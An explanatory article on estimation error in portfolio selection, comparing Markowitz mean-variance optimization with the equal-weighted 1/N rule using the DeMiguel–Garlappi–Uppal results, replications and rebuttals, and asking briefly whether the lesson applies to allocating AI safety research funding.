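# Estimation error and equal weighting: when a 1/N split beats an optimized allocation, and what that means for AI safety funding

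## Choosing a portfolio from estimated returns

Portfolio selection is the problem of dividing money among assets whose future returns are uncertain. The modern theory dates from 1952, when the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide the money if the investor cares only about the portfolio's average return and how widely that return varies. His method, mean-variance optimization, picks the split that gives the best trade-off between the two. A much older method, the 1/N rule, puts an equal fraction of the money into each of N assets, without using any estimate of their merits. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, trace the idea to about the fourth century, when Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand.

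Markowitz's method finds the best portfolio for an investor who knows the right inputs. Real investors have to estimate them, and they estimate badly enough that an equal split often does as well on new data. DeMiguel and colleagues tried fourteen optimizing models and found none that beat it consistently. People who fund AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also have a budget to divide. They choose among agendas, which are lines of research or policy work, each with its own account of how it would reduce the risk. Agendas have no record comparable to the decades of price data for stocks. Does the case for an equal split also apply to agendas, or does it depend on features of financial markets that research lacks?

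### The mean-variance problem

Write μ for the list of expected returns, one for each asset, measured in excess of the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a Treasury bill pays). Write w for the list of portfolio weights, the fraction of the money in each asset. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of how much each asset's return varies and how far each pair moves together. Then w′μ is the expected excess return of the portfolio, w′Σw is its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and Markowitz's investor chooses w to maximize

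w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw

The number γ is the investor's risk aversion, the price in expected return that the investor puts on variance. At the maximum the derivative μ − γΣw equals zero, so the solution is

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ

With one risky asset, this is μ/(γσ²), the expected excess return divided by risk aversion times variance. An asset with an expected excess return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% gets 0.08/(2 × 0.04), or all of the money, when γ is 2. When γ is 4, it gets half, and the rest stays in the safe asset. With many assets, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ also adjusts for overlap, so two assets that rise and fall together do not both get as much as they would alone. Risk aversion affects only the total invested in risky assets. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights cancels γ and gives the relative weights, Σ⁻¹μ/(1′Σ⁻¹μ), where 1 is a list of ones.

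Nobody observes μ or Σ, so the usual practice is to calculate averages and covariances from past returns and use them in the formula as if they were the true values. This is called a plug-in rule. It makes no adjustment for estimation error, which is the difference between a true value and the value inferred from limited data or judgment.

A portfolio always looks too good on the data it was built to fit, so a fair test is out of sample, using returns that played no part in choosing the weights. DeMiguel and colleagues compute the weights from the previous 120 months of returns, record what that portfolio earns in month 121, then move everything forward a month and repeat. They score the resulting returns in two main ways. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free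 return that an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio, computed as the mean minus γ/2 times the variance. The asset above, with a mean excess return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and, for an investor with a γ of 2, a certainty-equivalent excess return of 4%.

### Why expected returns are so hard to estimate

The average of T independent yearly returns has a standard error of σ/√T. With a yearly standard deviation of 20% and 25 years of data, that is 20/5, or 4 percentage points. If the true expected return is 8%, the historical average will fall outside 4% to 12% about one time in three. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 400 years of data.

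*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) proves that the accuracy of an estimated mean return depends only on the length of the record, not on how often returns are sampled. Logarithmic returns add up, so their average over a period depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel. Estimates of variance do improve with more frequent sampling, since each extra observation adds information about the size of the swings. Merton calculated that an estimate of the variance from yearly data has a standard deviation about nineteen times that of an estimate from daily data over the same years. At very short intervals, though, uncertainty about when the last trade took place outweighs the gain. An investor can thus learn a good deal about risk from a few years of daily prices but almost nothing about expected return.

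In Merton's data, the US stock market had an average yearly standard deviation of 20.4% from 1926 to 1978, so even 52 years of returns leave a standard error of 2.8 percentage points in the estimated expected return. Around the historical average excess return of about 8%, the 95% interval runs from under 3% to nearly 14%. The interval is this wide even for the whole market with a constant expected return. Merton also fitted three models of how the expected return might respond to changing risk, which gave average estimates of 8.3%, 10.4% and 12.0% a year over the same 52 years. He thought it unlikely that the return data could rule out any of the three.

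One could wait for more data or use older data. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, puts the average premium of US stocks at 5.44% over 97 years and warns that the error in such figures is still significant. Older data also come from a different economy. The standard deviation of returns in Merton's market was 27.9% a year up to 1946 and 13.8% afterwards. *Computing Efficient Frontiers* describes choosing how much history to use as a trade-off between estimation error and stationarity, the assumption that the quantities being estimated have not changed.

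### What a one-point mistake does to the weights

DeMiguel and colleagues show why errors of this size matter with a two-asset example. Both assets truly return 8% a year with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. For practical purposes they are the same asset, so the best relative weights are 50% each. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's mean return at 9% and gets everything else right.

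For two assets with equal volatility and correlation ρ, the inverse of the covariance matrix is a constant times a table with 1 on the diagonal and −ρ off it. The constant cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. What remains, treating the returns as excess returns in percent, is

- first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91
- sum: 0.17

The relative weights are 1.08/0.17 and −0.91/0.17, or 635% and −535%. The negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows the second asset, sells it, and puts the proceeds into the first.

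The correlation is doing most of the work here. Rearranging the same formula gives the first weight as

½ + [(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × (μ₁ − μ₂)/[2(μ₁ + μ₂)]

At a correlation of 0.99, the bracketed factor containing ρ is 199. At 0.5 it is 3, and the same one-point error moves the weights only to 59% and 41%. When two assets move almost identically, buying one and shorting the other looks almost riskless, so the formula takes a large long-short position even if their estimated returns differ only slightly.

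A false gap of one point is plausible even for assets this similar. Their errors largely move together, so the gap is easier to estimate than either mean. But with ten years of data, the gap still has a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance alone would produce a difference of at least one point about a quarter of the time.

The investor is harmed less than the weights suggest, but the harm is still serious. Both assets truly return 8%, so any mixture of them does too, whereas the formula's estimate is 14.4%. True volatility rises from 20% to 26%, the Sharpe ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and for a γ of 2 the certainty-equivalent return falls from 4.0% to 1.3%. The investor must also pay to borrow the shares, which Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, says costs about 1 or 2% of their value a year. On a short position of 535%, that is between 5 and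 11% of the investor's wealth, which could wipe out the whole return.

### Michaud's charge against optimizers

The finance practitioner Richard Michaud generalized the complaint in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989). He wrote that the major problem with mean-variance optimization is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than equal weighting.

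An optimizer amplifies errors in its inputs because it puts the most money where estimated returns are high and estimated risks are low, which is also where the estimates are most likely to be too favorable. Suppose ten unrelated assets have identical true returns, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the ten estimates will overshoot the truth by about 6 points on average. With 25 assets, the overshoot is about 8 points. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter that lists the hypersensitivity of optimized portfolios as a fallacy, describes the same mechanism and adds that the effect usually gets worse as the investor adds asset classes.

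Suppose the investor knows Σ but misjudges the means by a list of errors e. The weights are then off by (1/γ)Σ⁻¹e, and the certainty-equivalent return falls by e′Σ⁻¹e/(2γ). If the errors come from averaging T years of returns on N assets, the expected loss is N/(2γT). With 25 years of data and a γ of 2, that is 2 percentage points a year for two assets and 25 points for twenty-five assets. The loss with twenty-five assets is so large because nothing in the plug-in formula limits the size of the bets. The loss also grows with the square of the error in the weights, so it is small for minor misallocations but rises quickly as they get larger. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (Fonseca, 2026) proves the matching result for investors who ignore expected returns and only minimize variance.

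J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie tested this by simulation in 1981. In this kind of study, researchers generate artificial returns from known means and covariances, optimize a portfolio using only those returns, and then score it against the true values. Michaud and Michaud (2005) report in *Equity Optimization Issues V* that unconstrained optimization in Jobson and Korkie's study had little if any investment value on average, and that an equal split did far better.

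Michaud never concluded that investors should stop optimizing. In his 1989 article he says that optimization uses information efficiently and fits a client's objectives and constraints together, and he recommends adjusting the inputs and using sensible constraints. In *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) he names instability as one of its two worst limitations, but also complains that critics often fail to appreciate its robustness. He has a commercial stake in fixing optimization, since his firm holds the licence to a patented method that averages over many simulated optimizations.

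### Which errors cost the most

Means are much harder to estimate than variances, and errors in them also do more harm, according to a 1993 study by Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba. As described by Dupačová and Petráš (2015) in *A note on effect of errors in input parameters*, the study used monthly returns from 1980 to 1989 on ten randomly chosen stocks from the Dow Jones index and treated the historical figures as the truth. Chopra and Ziemba multiplied the means, the variances or the covariances by random errors of 5 to 20%, re-optimized without short selling, and averaged the loss in certainty equivalent over 100 draws. The average loss from errors in means was over ten times the loss from errors in variances and over twenty times the loss from errors in covariances.

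Those ratios apply to an investor with moderate risk tolerance. In *The Stochastic Programming Approach to Asset, Liability, and Wealth Management*, Ziemba (2003) compares three investors and reports that errors in means do about 3 times as much damage as errors in variances for the most cautious and 21 times as much for the most risk-tolerant. He rounds the overall ratio to 20:2:1 for means, variances and covariances, and advises investors to spend their money on good estimates of the mean.

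Bengtsson later repeated the study and found that the losses it reported may be almost 100 times too large if read as percentages of the investor's wealth. For a typical investor, the loss from 10% errors in the estimated mean returns drops from 2.6% to 0.04%. The original figures make sense as percentages of one month's certainty-equivalent return, which is only a few percent of wealth. The ranking of the different kinds of error doesn't change, because the same correction applies to all of them.

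Dupačová and Petráš found that the ranking reverses for more risk-averse investors, for whom errors in variances cause the larger losses. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this result. If their baseline corresponds to a risk aversion of 4, which would make their loss figures match Bengtsson's, the reversal starts at around 20. Bengtsson treats 3 to 10 as the plausible range and calls 25 very conservative.

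Short selling makes more difference. Bengtsson estimated the errors in each input for 30 Dow stocks over ten years. The typical error was about 61% of the true value for means, 7% for variances and 14% for covariances, so giving every input the same percentage error, as Chopra and Ziemba did, understates the effect of errors in the means. With errors of realistic size, a risk aversion of 5 and no short selling, errors in the means cost 0.38% of wealth over a month and errors in the covariance matrix cost 0.02%. When Bengtsson let each weight go down to −10%, the costs rose to 1.12% and 0.71%. At a risk aversion of 10, errors in the covariance matrix cost more than errors in the means.

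Bengtsson also calculated the loss from splitting a portfolio equally among the 30 stocks. At a risk aversion of 5 and without short selling, it was 0.58%, more than the loss from wrong means. But this comparison favours optimization because it treats ten-year average returns as the true means, including 2.15% a month for Coca-Cola and −0.15% for IBM. Part of that spread is luck, and the loss calculated for the equal split includes the gains it missed by not exploiting that luck.

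Michaud and Michaud reject the 1993 result because, they argue, only a full simulation can show how portfolios built on mistaken estimates perform. Their better argument is that a portfolio of N assets needs N means but N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 125,250 for 500 stocks, and commercial risk models often work from 60 months of returns. Risk estimates can therefore be a serious problem too for large stock portfolios. Fonseca's literature review still lists the greater harm from errors in expected returns as a central finding, and the evidence supports it for a modest number of options without short selling.

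### Shrinkage

An investor who knows that the estimates are noisy can discount them before optimizing. Shrinkage means pulling noisy estimates towards a common value, and pulling harder when the noise is larger. Suppose that the true merits of the options are scattered around a common average with standard deviation τ. Each observation of an option equals its true merit plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, and there are n observations of each. If both scatters follow the bell curve, the best estimate of an option's merit is the common average plus its observed distance from that average multiplied by

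τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

This factor is the share of the observed differences that an investor should treat as real. If true expected returns differ by about 2 points from asset to asset, with 20% yearly noise and 25 years of data, the factor is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. An investor should then treat an asset whose past returns beat the average by 4 points as 0.8 points better. The factor would be 0.5 with 100 years of data and about 0.01 with one year.

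In practice τ is also unknown, and analysts usually estimate it, or the whole factor, from the same data. *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024) notes that shrinkage is often interpreted this way, as empirical Bayes, in which the data supply both the prior belief and the evidence. DeMiguel and colleagues test a version that pulls each mean towards the estimated return of the minimum-variance portfolio. They also point out that a ban on short selling works like shrinkage, because it changes the weights in the same way as raising the estimated returns of the assets that the formula would otherwise sell short.

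Shrinking the estimated means is not enough to produce sensible weights. If it cut the false gap in the two-asset example from one point to a fifth of a point, the formula would still put 167% in one asset and −67% in the other. Even complete shrinkage does not necessarily produce the 1/N rule. Once all the estimated returns are equal, the formula gives the minimum-variance portfolio, which is an equal split only if the risks are suitably alike.

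The factor also applies when the observations are reviewers' scores for a grant proposal or experts' guesses about a research agenda, rather than returns. But the term σ²/n assumes that the errors are independent. If twenty experts share a blind spot, averaging their guesses doesn't reduce the error it causes.

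## The 2009 test: fourteen optimizing models against an equal split

Shrinkage is one of many ways economists have proposed to protect an optimizer from estimation error. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested whether any of these remedies beats the 1/N rule on seven sets of real monthly returns. None of the fourteen models they tried was consistently better in Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover, the amount of trading a strategy requires. They also calculated that an investor with 25 assets would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns before the plug-in rule would beat 1/N on average.

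### The models and the data

The models differ in how they deal with estimation error. The 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues sorts them into five groups:

- The plug-in rule ignores the problem.
- Three Bayesian models combine the data with a prior belief. One has a prior so vague that, with 120 months of data, its only effect is to multiply the covariance matrix by 1 + 1/120, an increase of less than 1%. Another, called Bayes-Stein, shrinks the means towards the return of the minimum-variance portfolio. The last shrinks them towards the predictions of a theory of asset prices.
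- Three models reduce what the investor has to estimate. The minimum-variance portfolio ignores expected returns. The market portfolio holds every asset in proportion to its market value. A model by Craig MacKinlay and Ľuboš Pástor assumes that expected returns and covariances share a hidden cause and estimates them together.
- Four models restrict the weights. Three of them ban short selling in the plug-in, Bayes-Stein and minimum-variance portfolios. The other minimizes variance but must give each asset at least half of an equal share.
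- Three models are mixtures. One combines the plug-in and minimum-variance portfolios, and another combines minimum variance with 1/N. The third is designed for an investor who fears the worst case, and it too works out as a mixture of plug-in and minimum variance.

The draft gives separate results for twelve of the fourteen models. It leaves out the vague-prior model, which is nearly identical to the plug-in rule, and the worst-case model, which always falls between two portfolios already in the tables.

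In three of the data sets, the investor divides money among ten sectors of the S&P 500 (1981 to 2002), ten US industries (1963 to 2004) or eight national stock markets (1970 to 2001). Each also includes a broad market index. A fourth has only three assets: the US market and two long-short portfolios, one betting on small companies and the other on companies that are cheap relative to their book value. The other three use the same twenty portfolios of US stocks, grouped by company size and price relative to book value, and add one, three or four broad portfolios like those in the fourth. The draft leaves out the results with three additions because they are so similar to the results with one.

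When DeMiguel and colleagues used estimation windows of 60 months instead of 120, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### What happened out of sample

For the S&P sectors, the best portfolio in hindsight had an in-sample monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3848, about twice the 0.1876 of an equal split. When DeMiguel and colleagues used the plug-in rule to set the weights in advance, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.0794. The rule's certainty-equivalent return was 0.31% a month, against 0.69% for the equal split.

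The plug-in rule also traded far more than the equal split. Turnover is the total size of a month's trades as a share of wealth. It was about 3% for the equal split, which needs a little trading because price changes push the weights away from 1/N, and 119% for the plug-in rule. The draft's Sharpe ratios leave out trading costs, so they overstate how well an investor using the rule would have done.

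The weights were often absurd. In the international data, the plug-in rule's weight on the world index ranged from −148,195% to +116,828%. The minimum-variance portfolio, which uses the same covariances but no estimated means, kept it between −140% and +124%. Two features of the test make the plug-in weights more extreme. First, the world index is close to a combination of the eight national markets, so a long-short trade between them looks almost riskless. Second, DeMiguel and colleagues scale the weights to sum to one, which makes them enormous when the unscaled weights sum to nearly zero.

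These are the monthly Sharpe ratios in the draft for 1/N, the in-sample optimum and two of the models that ban short selling:

| Data set (number of assets) | 1/N | Best in hindsight | Plug-in, no short selling | Minimum variance, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P sectors (11) | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| Industries (11) | 0.135 | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.143 |
| International (9) | 0.128 | 0.209 | 0.085 | 0.150 |
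| Market, size and value (3) | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.108 | 0.249 |
| Twenty stock portfolios plus one (21) | 0.162 | 0.510 | 0.198 | 0.155 |
| Twenty stock portfolios plus four (24) | 0.175 | 0.536 | 0.202 | 0.358 |

Minimum variance without short selling has a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six data sets, but the difference is statistically significant only on the last. Its Sharpe ratio is significantly lower than that of 1/N on the S&P sectors.

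A difference that fails a significance test may still be real. The sector data leave 144 months for the test, which gives a monthly Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.08. Even the large gap between 1/N and the plug-in rule on those data has a P-value of 0.12. So the results are good evidence that no model reliably beats 1/N across these data sets, but weaker evidence that a particular model is no better than 1/N.

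### The models that came closest

The draft also ranks the models on each data set and adds up the ranks. On the Sharpe ratio, three optimizing models finished ahead of 1/N, and none of them uses estimated means. One was minimum variance without short selling. The other two were minimum variance with a floor of half an equal share for each asset, and a mixture of minimum variance and 1/N, so both are partly equal splits. The margins were small, with rank totals of 30, 32 and 33 against 34 for 1/N.

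For an investor with a risk aversion of 1, who cares relatively little about variance, 1/N had a higher certainty-equivalent return than every model. At a risk aversion of 5 or 10, five of the optimizing models did better than 1/N. An equal split doesn't account for how risky each asset is, and this hurts a cautious investor more.

The ban on short selling helps because it works like shrinkage, as explained earlier. An investor who may not sell short chooses the same weights as one who is free to do so but maximizes

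w′(μ + λ) − (γ/2) w′Σw

where λ lists the amounts that the ban in effect adds to the estimated returns. The amount is zero for any asset the investor holds. In the earlier example of two nearly identical assets, it is 0.91 points for the second asset. That raises the asset's estimated return from 8% to 8.91%, just enough to lift its weight from −535% to zero. All the money goes into the first asset. Since the two assets are really the same, this mistake costs almost nothing: volatility is 20%, compared with 19.95% for an equal split.

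Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma found a similar effect for the minimum-variance portfolio in 2003. A minimum-variance optimizer shorts assets whose estimated covariances with the others are unusually high. Such estimates are more likely to be overestimates, and a ban on short selling works much like shrinking them.

The ban on short selling does not improve the estimated means, which the plug-in rule still uses to choose which few assets to hold. Even with the ban, the rule had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six data sets. The ban hurts performance when the estimates are good. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a market of ten assets with known means and covariances. With 120 months of data, the ban raised the plug-in rule's monthly Sharpe ratio from about zero to 0.097. With 6,000 months, it lowered the ratio from 0.142 to 0.128.

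### How much data the plug-in rule needs

Optimizing beats an equal split when it loses less from not knowing the true distribution of returns. S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, and S_ew is that of an equal split. With the right weights, the investor gets a certainty-equivalent return of S*²/(2γ) above the risk-free rate.

An investor who uses 1/N still has to decide how much to put into risky assets overall. With the best choice, the certainty-equivalent return is S_ew²/(2γ), so the loss from splitting equally is

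(S*² − S_ew²)/(2γ)

The plug-in rule's expected loss, if the investor knows the covariances and estimates the means from M months of returns, is N/(2γM). This is the formula from the previous section, with months in place of years. Risk aversion cancels when one loss is set against the other, and 1/N does better on average if

S*² − S_ew² < N/M

The left side is the loss from ignoring the differences between assets, and the right side is the loss from estimating them with error, which rises with the number of assets and falls as data accumulate. The two losses are equal when M = N/(S*² − S_ew²).

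The answer is very sensitive to the two Sharpe ratios, as these results for 25 assets show:

| Best monthly Sharpe ratio | Monthly Sharpe ratio of 1/N | Months needed, covariances known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 833 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 1,553 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 3,086 |
| 0.144 | 0.123 | 4,324 |

DeMiguel and colleagues' headline figure of about 3,000 months comes from the case with Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, which they chose to represent the US stock market. The last row assumes that the best portfolio has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, or 0.5/√12 a month, and that an equal split achieves 85% of it. These assumptions differ only slightly from those in the row above, but they require more than a century of additional data. Doubling the number of assets doubles every figure in the last column.

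If the investor must estimate the covariances too, the condition for 1/N to win becomes kS*² − S_ew² < h, where

- k = [M/(M − N − 2)] × [2 − M(M − 2)/((M − N − 1)(M − N − 4))]
- h = NM(M − 2)/[(M − N − 1)(M − N − 2)(M − N − 4)]

For the case in the last row, this raises the requirement from about 4,300 months to about 4,500. If the investor knew the means and had to estimate only the covariances, h would drop out and about 177 months would be enough. The need for centuries of data therefore comes almost entirely from having to estimate expected returns.

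The formula also explains the result for the S&P sectors. The in-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.385 overstates S* because the weights fit the noise in 264 months of data, which adds roughly N/264 to the squared ratio. With that subtracted, the full formula gives a break-even point of a little over 200 months of data, and the plug-in rule had only 120.

The break-even formula covers only the plug-in rule, so DeMiguel and colleagues used simulations to study the other models. They generated 2,000 years of monthly returns in which one common factor drives all the assets and each asset has independent noise. When this noise had a yearly standard deviation of about 20%, as in US stocks, an equal split was already close to the best portfolio. With ten assets, the plug-in rule did worse than an equal split when given 360 months of data and slightly better when given 6,000, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.142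 against 0.136. With 25 or 50 assets, it did worse even with 6,000 months. Shrinking the estimated means did little to reduce the amount of data needed to beat an equal split.

It takes far less data for an optimizer to beat an equal split when the equal split is a poor portfolio. In a simulation with noise raised to 75% a year, far above the level in the real data, an equal split of ten assets had a monthly Sharpe ratio of only 0.084, because it put as much money in the noisiest assets as in the calmest. Minimum variance without short selling reached 0.140 with just 120 months of data.

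Investors can also use information other than past returns. The draft tests a method by Michael Brandt, Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov that sets weights according to features such as a company's size, how cheap its stock is and its recent performance. The method requires estimating only a few numbers, however many assets there are. With 100 stock portfolios, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.364, significantly higher than the 0.122 for 1/N, but it required 143 times as much trading.

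DeMiguel and colleagues propose 1/N "merely as a reasonable benchmark" that a more complicated strategy ought to beat, not as the best policy for every situation. They expect optimizing models to win when there are few assets, the record is long and the best portfolio has a much higher Sharpe ratio than an equal split. Critics later disputed whether 60 or 120 months of data give an optimizer a fair chance.

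### Why another calculation gives 3,205 months

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a break-even condition for the Sharpe ratio instead of the certainty-equivalent return. If there are many assets and many months of data, the plug-in rule's Sharpe ratio settles close to

S* × √[(1 − η)/(1 + η/S*²)]

where η is the number of assets divided by the number of months. Let δ be the fraction of S* that an equal split achieves. Then 1/N has the higher Sharpe ratio if

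η > (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²/S*²)

They take a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 for the best portfolio and a δ of 85%, which they find plausible partly because they prove that 1/N approaches the optimum in some markets with a single common factor. The right side is then about 0.78%, so the plug-in rule needs 3,205 months for 25 assets and 6,410 for 50. (Without rounding the percentage, the first figure is 3,214.)

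The same assumptions gave 4,324 months in the earlier calculation, even though it favored the plug-in rule by assuming that the investor knew the covariances. The gap comes mainly from the size of the bets. Halving or doubling every risky position changes the certainty-equivalent return but not the Sharpe ratio, and the plug-in investor bets too much because he mistakes noise in the estimated means for real opportunity. DeMiguel and colleagues let the 1/N investor choose the best total amount to put into risky assets, to isolate the loss from splitting that amount equally, but they give the plug-in investor no such help.

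Suppose the plug-in investor could also scale every position by the best constant. With known covariances, that constant is

S*²/(S*² + N/M)

For 25 assets and 120 months of data, the best scaling factor is 0.09, so the investor should take positions about one-eleventh as large as the plug-in rule gives. The best scaling multiplies the break-even point by δ², reducing it from 4,324 months to 3,124. The remaining 90 months between this and Yuan and Zhou's result come from estimating the covariances, which their condition includes.

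Choosing the best scale requires knowing S*, which no real investor does. The better estimate is therefore 4,300 months for an investor who follows the plug-in formula literally. For one who uses the formula only to set the proportions and has another way to limit total risk, it is 3,200 months, which is still more than 250 years.

### The same test on data to 2023

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. With 120-month windows, the out-of-sample results for the S&P sectors and the international markets come entirely from years after the original data end. The other series start in 1982, so roughly the first twelve years of their out-of-sample results overlap with the original study.

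Again, no model beat 1/N on every data set. With the same windows, the monthly Sharpe ratios for 1/N and two of the optimizing models were:

| Data set | 1/N | Plug-in | Minimum variance, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P sectors | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.191 |
| Industries | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.239 |
| International | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Market, size and value | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.073 |
| Twenty stock portfolios plus one | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.220 |
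| Twenty stock portfolios plus four | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.143 |

Gelmini and Uberti count 19 cases in which one of the original models had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N, up from 5 in the original study. For certainty-equivalent returns, the count rose from 2 to 12. They use a lenient significance threshold of 10%. If every model were exactly as good as 1/N, about 7 of the 72 Sharpe-ratio comparisons would still look like wins by luck. At 5%, there are 11 wins where luck would produce 3 or 4, so some of the models probably did beat an equal split on some of the data.

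Trading costs would wipe out six of these 19 wins. Gelmini and Uberti say they subtract costs of 0.5% of the amount traded, but not all their figures can include these costs. In the international data, the plug-in rule's reported turnover averages 787 times the investor's wealth a month. Trading that much would cost about four times the investor's wealth every month, yet the reported average return is positive. The six wins belong to models whose reported turnover would cost between 1.3% and 3.6% of wealth a month, which is more than their advantage. Most of the other 13 belong to models that trade much less, including those that ban short selling.

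Gelmini and Uberti attribute the extra wins to the higher volatility of recent markets, though they did not test this explanation. They cite a remark in the 2009 article that optimizers should do better when assets are more volatile. But that remark is about the independent noise in each asset, as in the simulation with 75% noise. Volatility from a crisis that makes all stocks fall together gives an optimizer no obvious advantage over an equal split.

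They also added a newer model, equal risk contribution, which sets the weights so that every asset contributes the same share of the portfolio's total risk. It uses the covariance matrix but no estimated means. It beat 1/N significantly on three data sets, more often than any other model. Two of these gains were very small, such as 0.231 against 0.221 for the industries, but they were still significant because the portfolio moves so closely with an equal split that even a slight difference can be distinguished from noise. The model did significantly worse than 1/N on the data set with three assets.

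The clearest pattern in the replication is that the optimizing models did better with more data. The original models had 8 significant wins on the Sharpe ratio with 60-month windows and 19 with 120-month windows. When Gelmini and Uberti kept all the earlier data instead of dropping the oldest month each time, the number rose to 24. On the twenty stock portfolios plus one, the plug-in rule then had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.374, about twice that of 1/N, and its turnover was low enough that it kept most of this advantage after trading costs. The best portfolio in hindsight had a Sharpe ratio of 0.479 on those data, against 0.189 for an equal split. After a correction for overfitting, the break-even formula implies that the plug-in rule needed a little under 250 months of data to match an equal split there, and it had almost twice that many by the end of the test.

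## The defence of optimization and the dispute over the evidence

DeMiguel and colleagues gave their optimizers average returns from the previous five or ten years. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the success of 1/N to this input, not to a flaw in optimization itself. It argues that with more sensible forecasts, optimized portfolios usually beat an equal split on new data. Other economists have since changed the inputs, test design or data, and still disagree about how often optimization wins.

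### Long-run averages instead of recent ones

Collins retells one of their examples in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In February 2009, the trailing 60-month return of the S&P 500 was −5.66%, while a major bond index had returned about 3%. Anyone who took these figures as forecasts would have little reason to hold stocks. Page told White, a finance journalist, that no thoughtful investor would extrapolate from such short samples. Markowitz never proposed doing so either. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell point out in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation* that his 1952 article calls for inputs that combine statistics with practical judgment.

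Kritzman and his co-authors built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 data sets containing 1,028 return series, and compared them with 1/N and with the market portfolio. They deliberately kept the expected returns simple, and tested three versions. The first used no expected returns, which gives the minimum-variance portfolio. The second used a risk premium for each asset, estimated from a long record and fixed before the test began. Turkington's article in Benefits Canada, *Can We Trust Portfolio Optimization?*, puts the length of that record at around 50 years. The third used an average of all the data available at each point in the test. According to Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation*, a reader's notes on the study, the researchers estimated covariances over the previous 5, 10 or 20 years. Optimized portfolios usually had higher Sharpe ratios than 1/N, even when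 the optimizer used only the covariances.

The success of minimum variance fits the 2009 results better than the dispute suggests, because the models that slightly beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio there also ignored expected returns. The long-run premiums are a more direct challenge. But even after fifty years, their standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, which is small enough to show that stocks have a higher expected return than cash, but usually too large to rank one industry above another.

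Kritzman and his co-authors also report that arbitrary but plausible assumptions about returns were enough to beat 1/N. This is weaker evidence, because anyone choosing plausible figures in 2010 already knew roughly how the preceding decades had turned out. They also had a commercial interest in the answer, since they belonged to State Street Associates, which advises large investors on how to divide their money.

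Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) go too far when they say, in a short restatement also titled *In Defense of Optimization*, that the case for 1/N implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. An equal split can be the better choice even when the estimates contain real information, if their errors harm performance more than the information improves it.

### How the 2009 test scaled the bets

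Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It’s All in the Timing*, trace much of the optimizer's poor showing to the design of the 2009 test. Scaling the plug-in weights to sum to one gives a portfolio with an estimated return of

μ′Σ⁻¹μ/(1′Σ⁻¹μ)

This return can be far higher than the estimated return of any single asset, and it grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. The investor is then aiming for a very high return that exists only in the estimates. Kirby and Ostdiek instead set the optimizer to match the estimated return of an equal split at the lowest possible risk. This version beat 1/N on most of the 2009 data sets before trading costs, according to the summary in Chen and Cai's *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025).

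The earlier example of two nearly identical assets shows why the target return matters. With estimated returns of 9% and 8%, the scaled plug-in weights of 635% and −535% correspond to a target of 14.4%. If the target is instead 8.5%, the estimated return of an equal split, the only weights that meet it are 50% and 50%, so the false gap between the assets doesn't distort the weights. With more than two assets, the optimizer can still use the covariances to reduce risk.

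Simulations by Allen and colleagues support the criticism. The researchers gave two optimizers the same mildly informative forecasts for 100 stocks. The optimizer that divided its weights by their sum had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.14, slightly below the 0.16 of an equal split. The other, which had to satisfy the budget while choosing the weights, reached 0.39.

Trading costs remained a problem for Kirby and Ostdiek's version, so they proposed two strategies that trade less, both of which beat 1/N after costs. One sets the weights using only estimates of each asset's volatility, and the other uses estimates of each asset's return relative to its risk.

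### How much forecasting skill is enough

A fair comparison also depends on how good the investor's forecasts are. Allen and colleagues measure skill by the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecast and actual returns. Earlier studies put it between 0 and 0.1. An IC of 0.07 means the forecasts explain about 0.5% of the variation in returns and get the direction right 53.5% of the time. Investors can check their skill against new returns every month, but funders of AI safety research have no such stream of outcomes.

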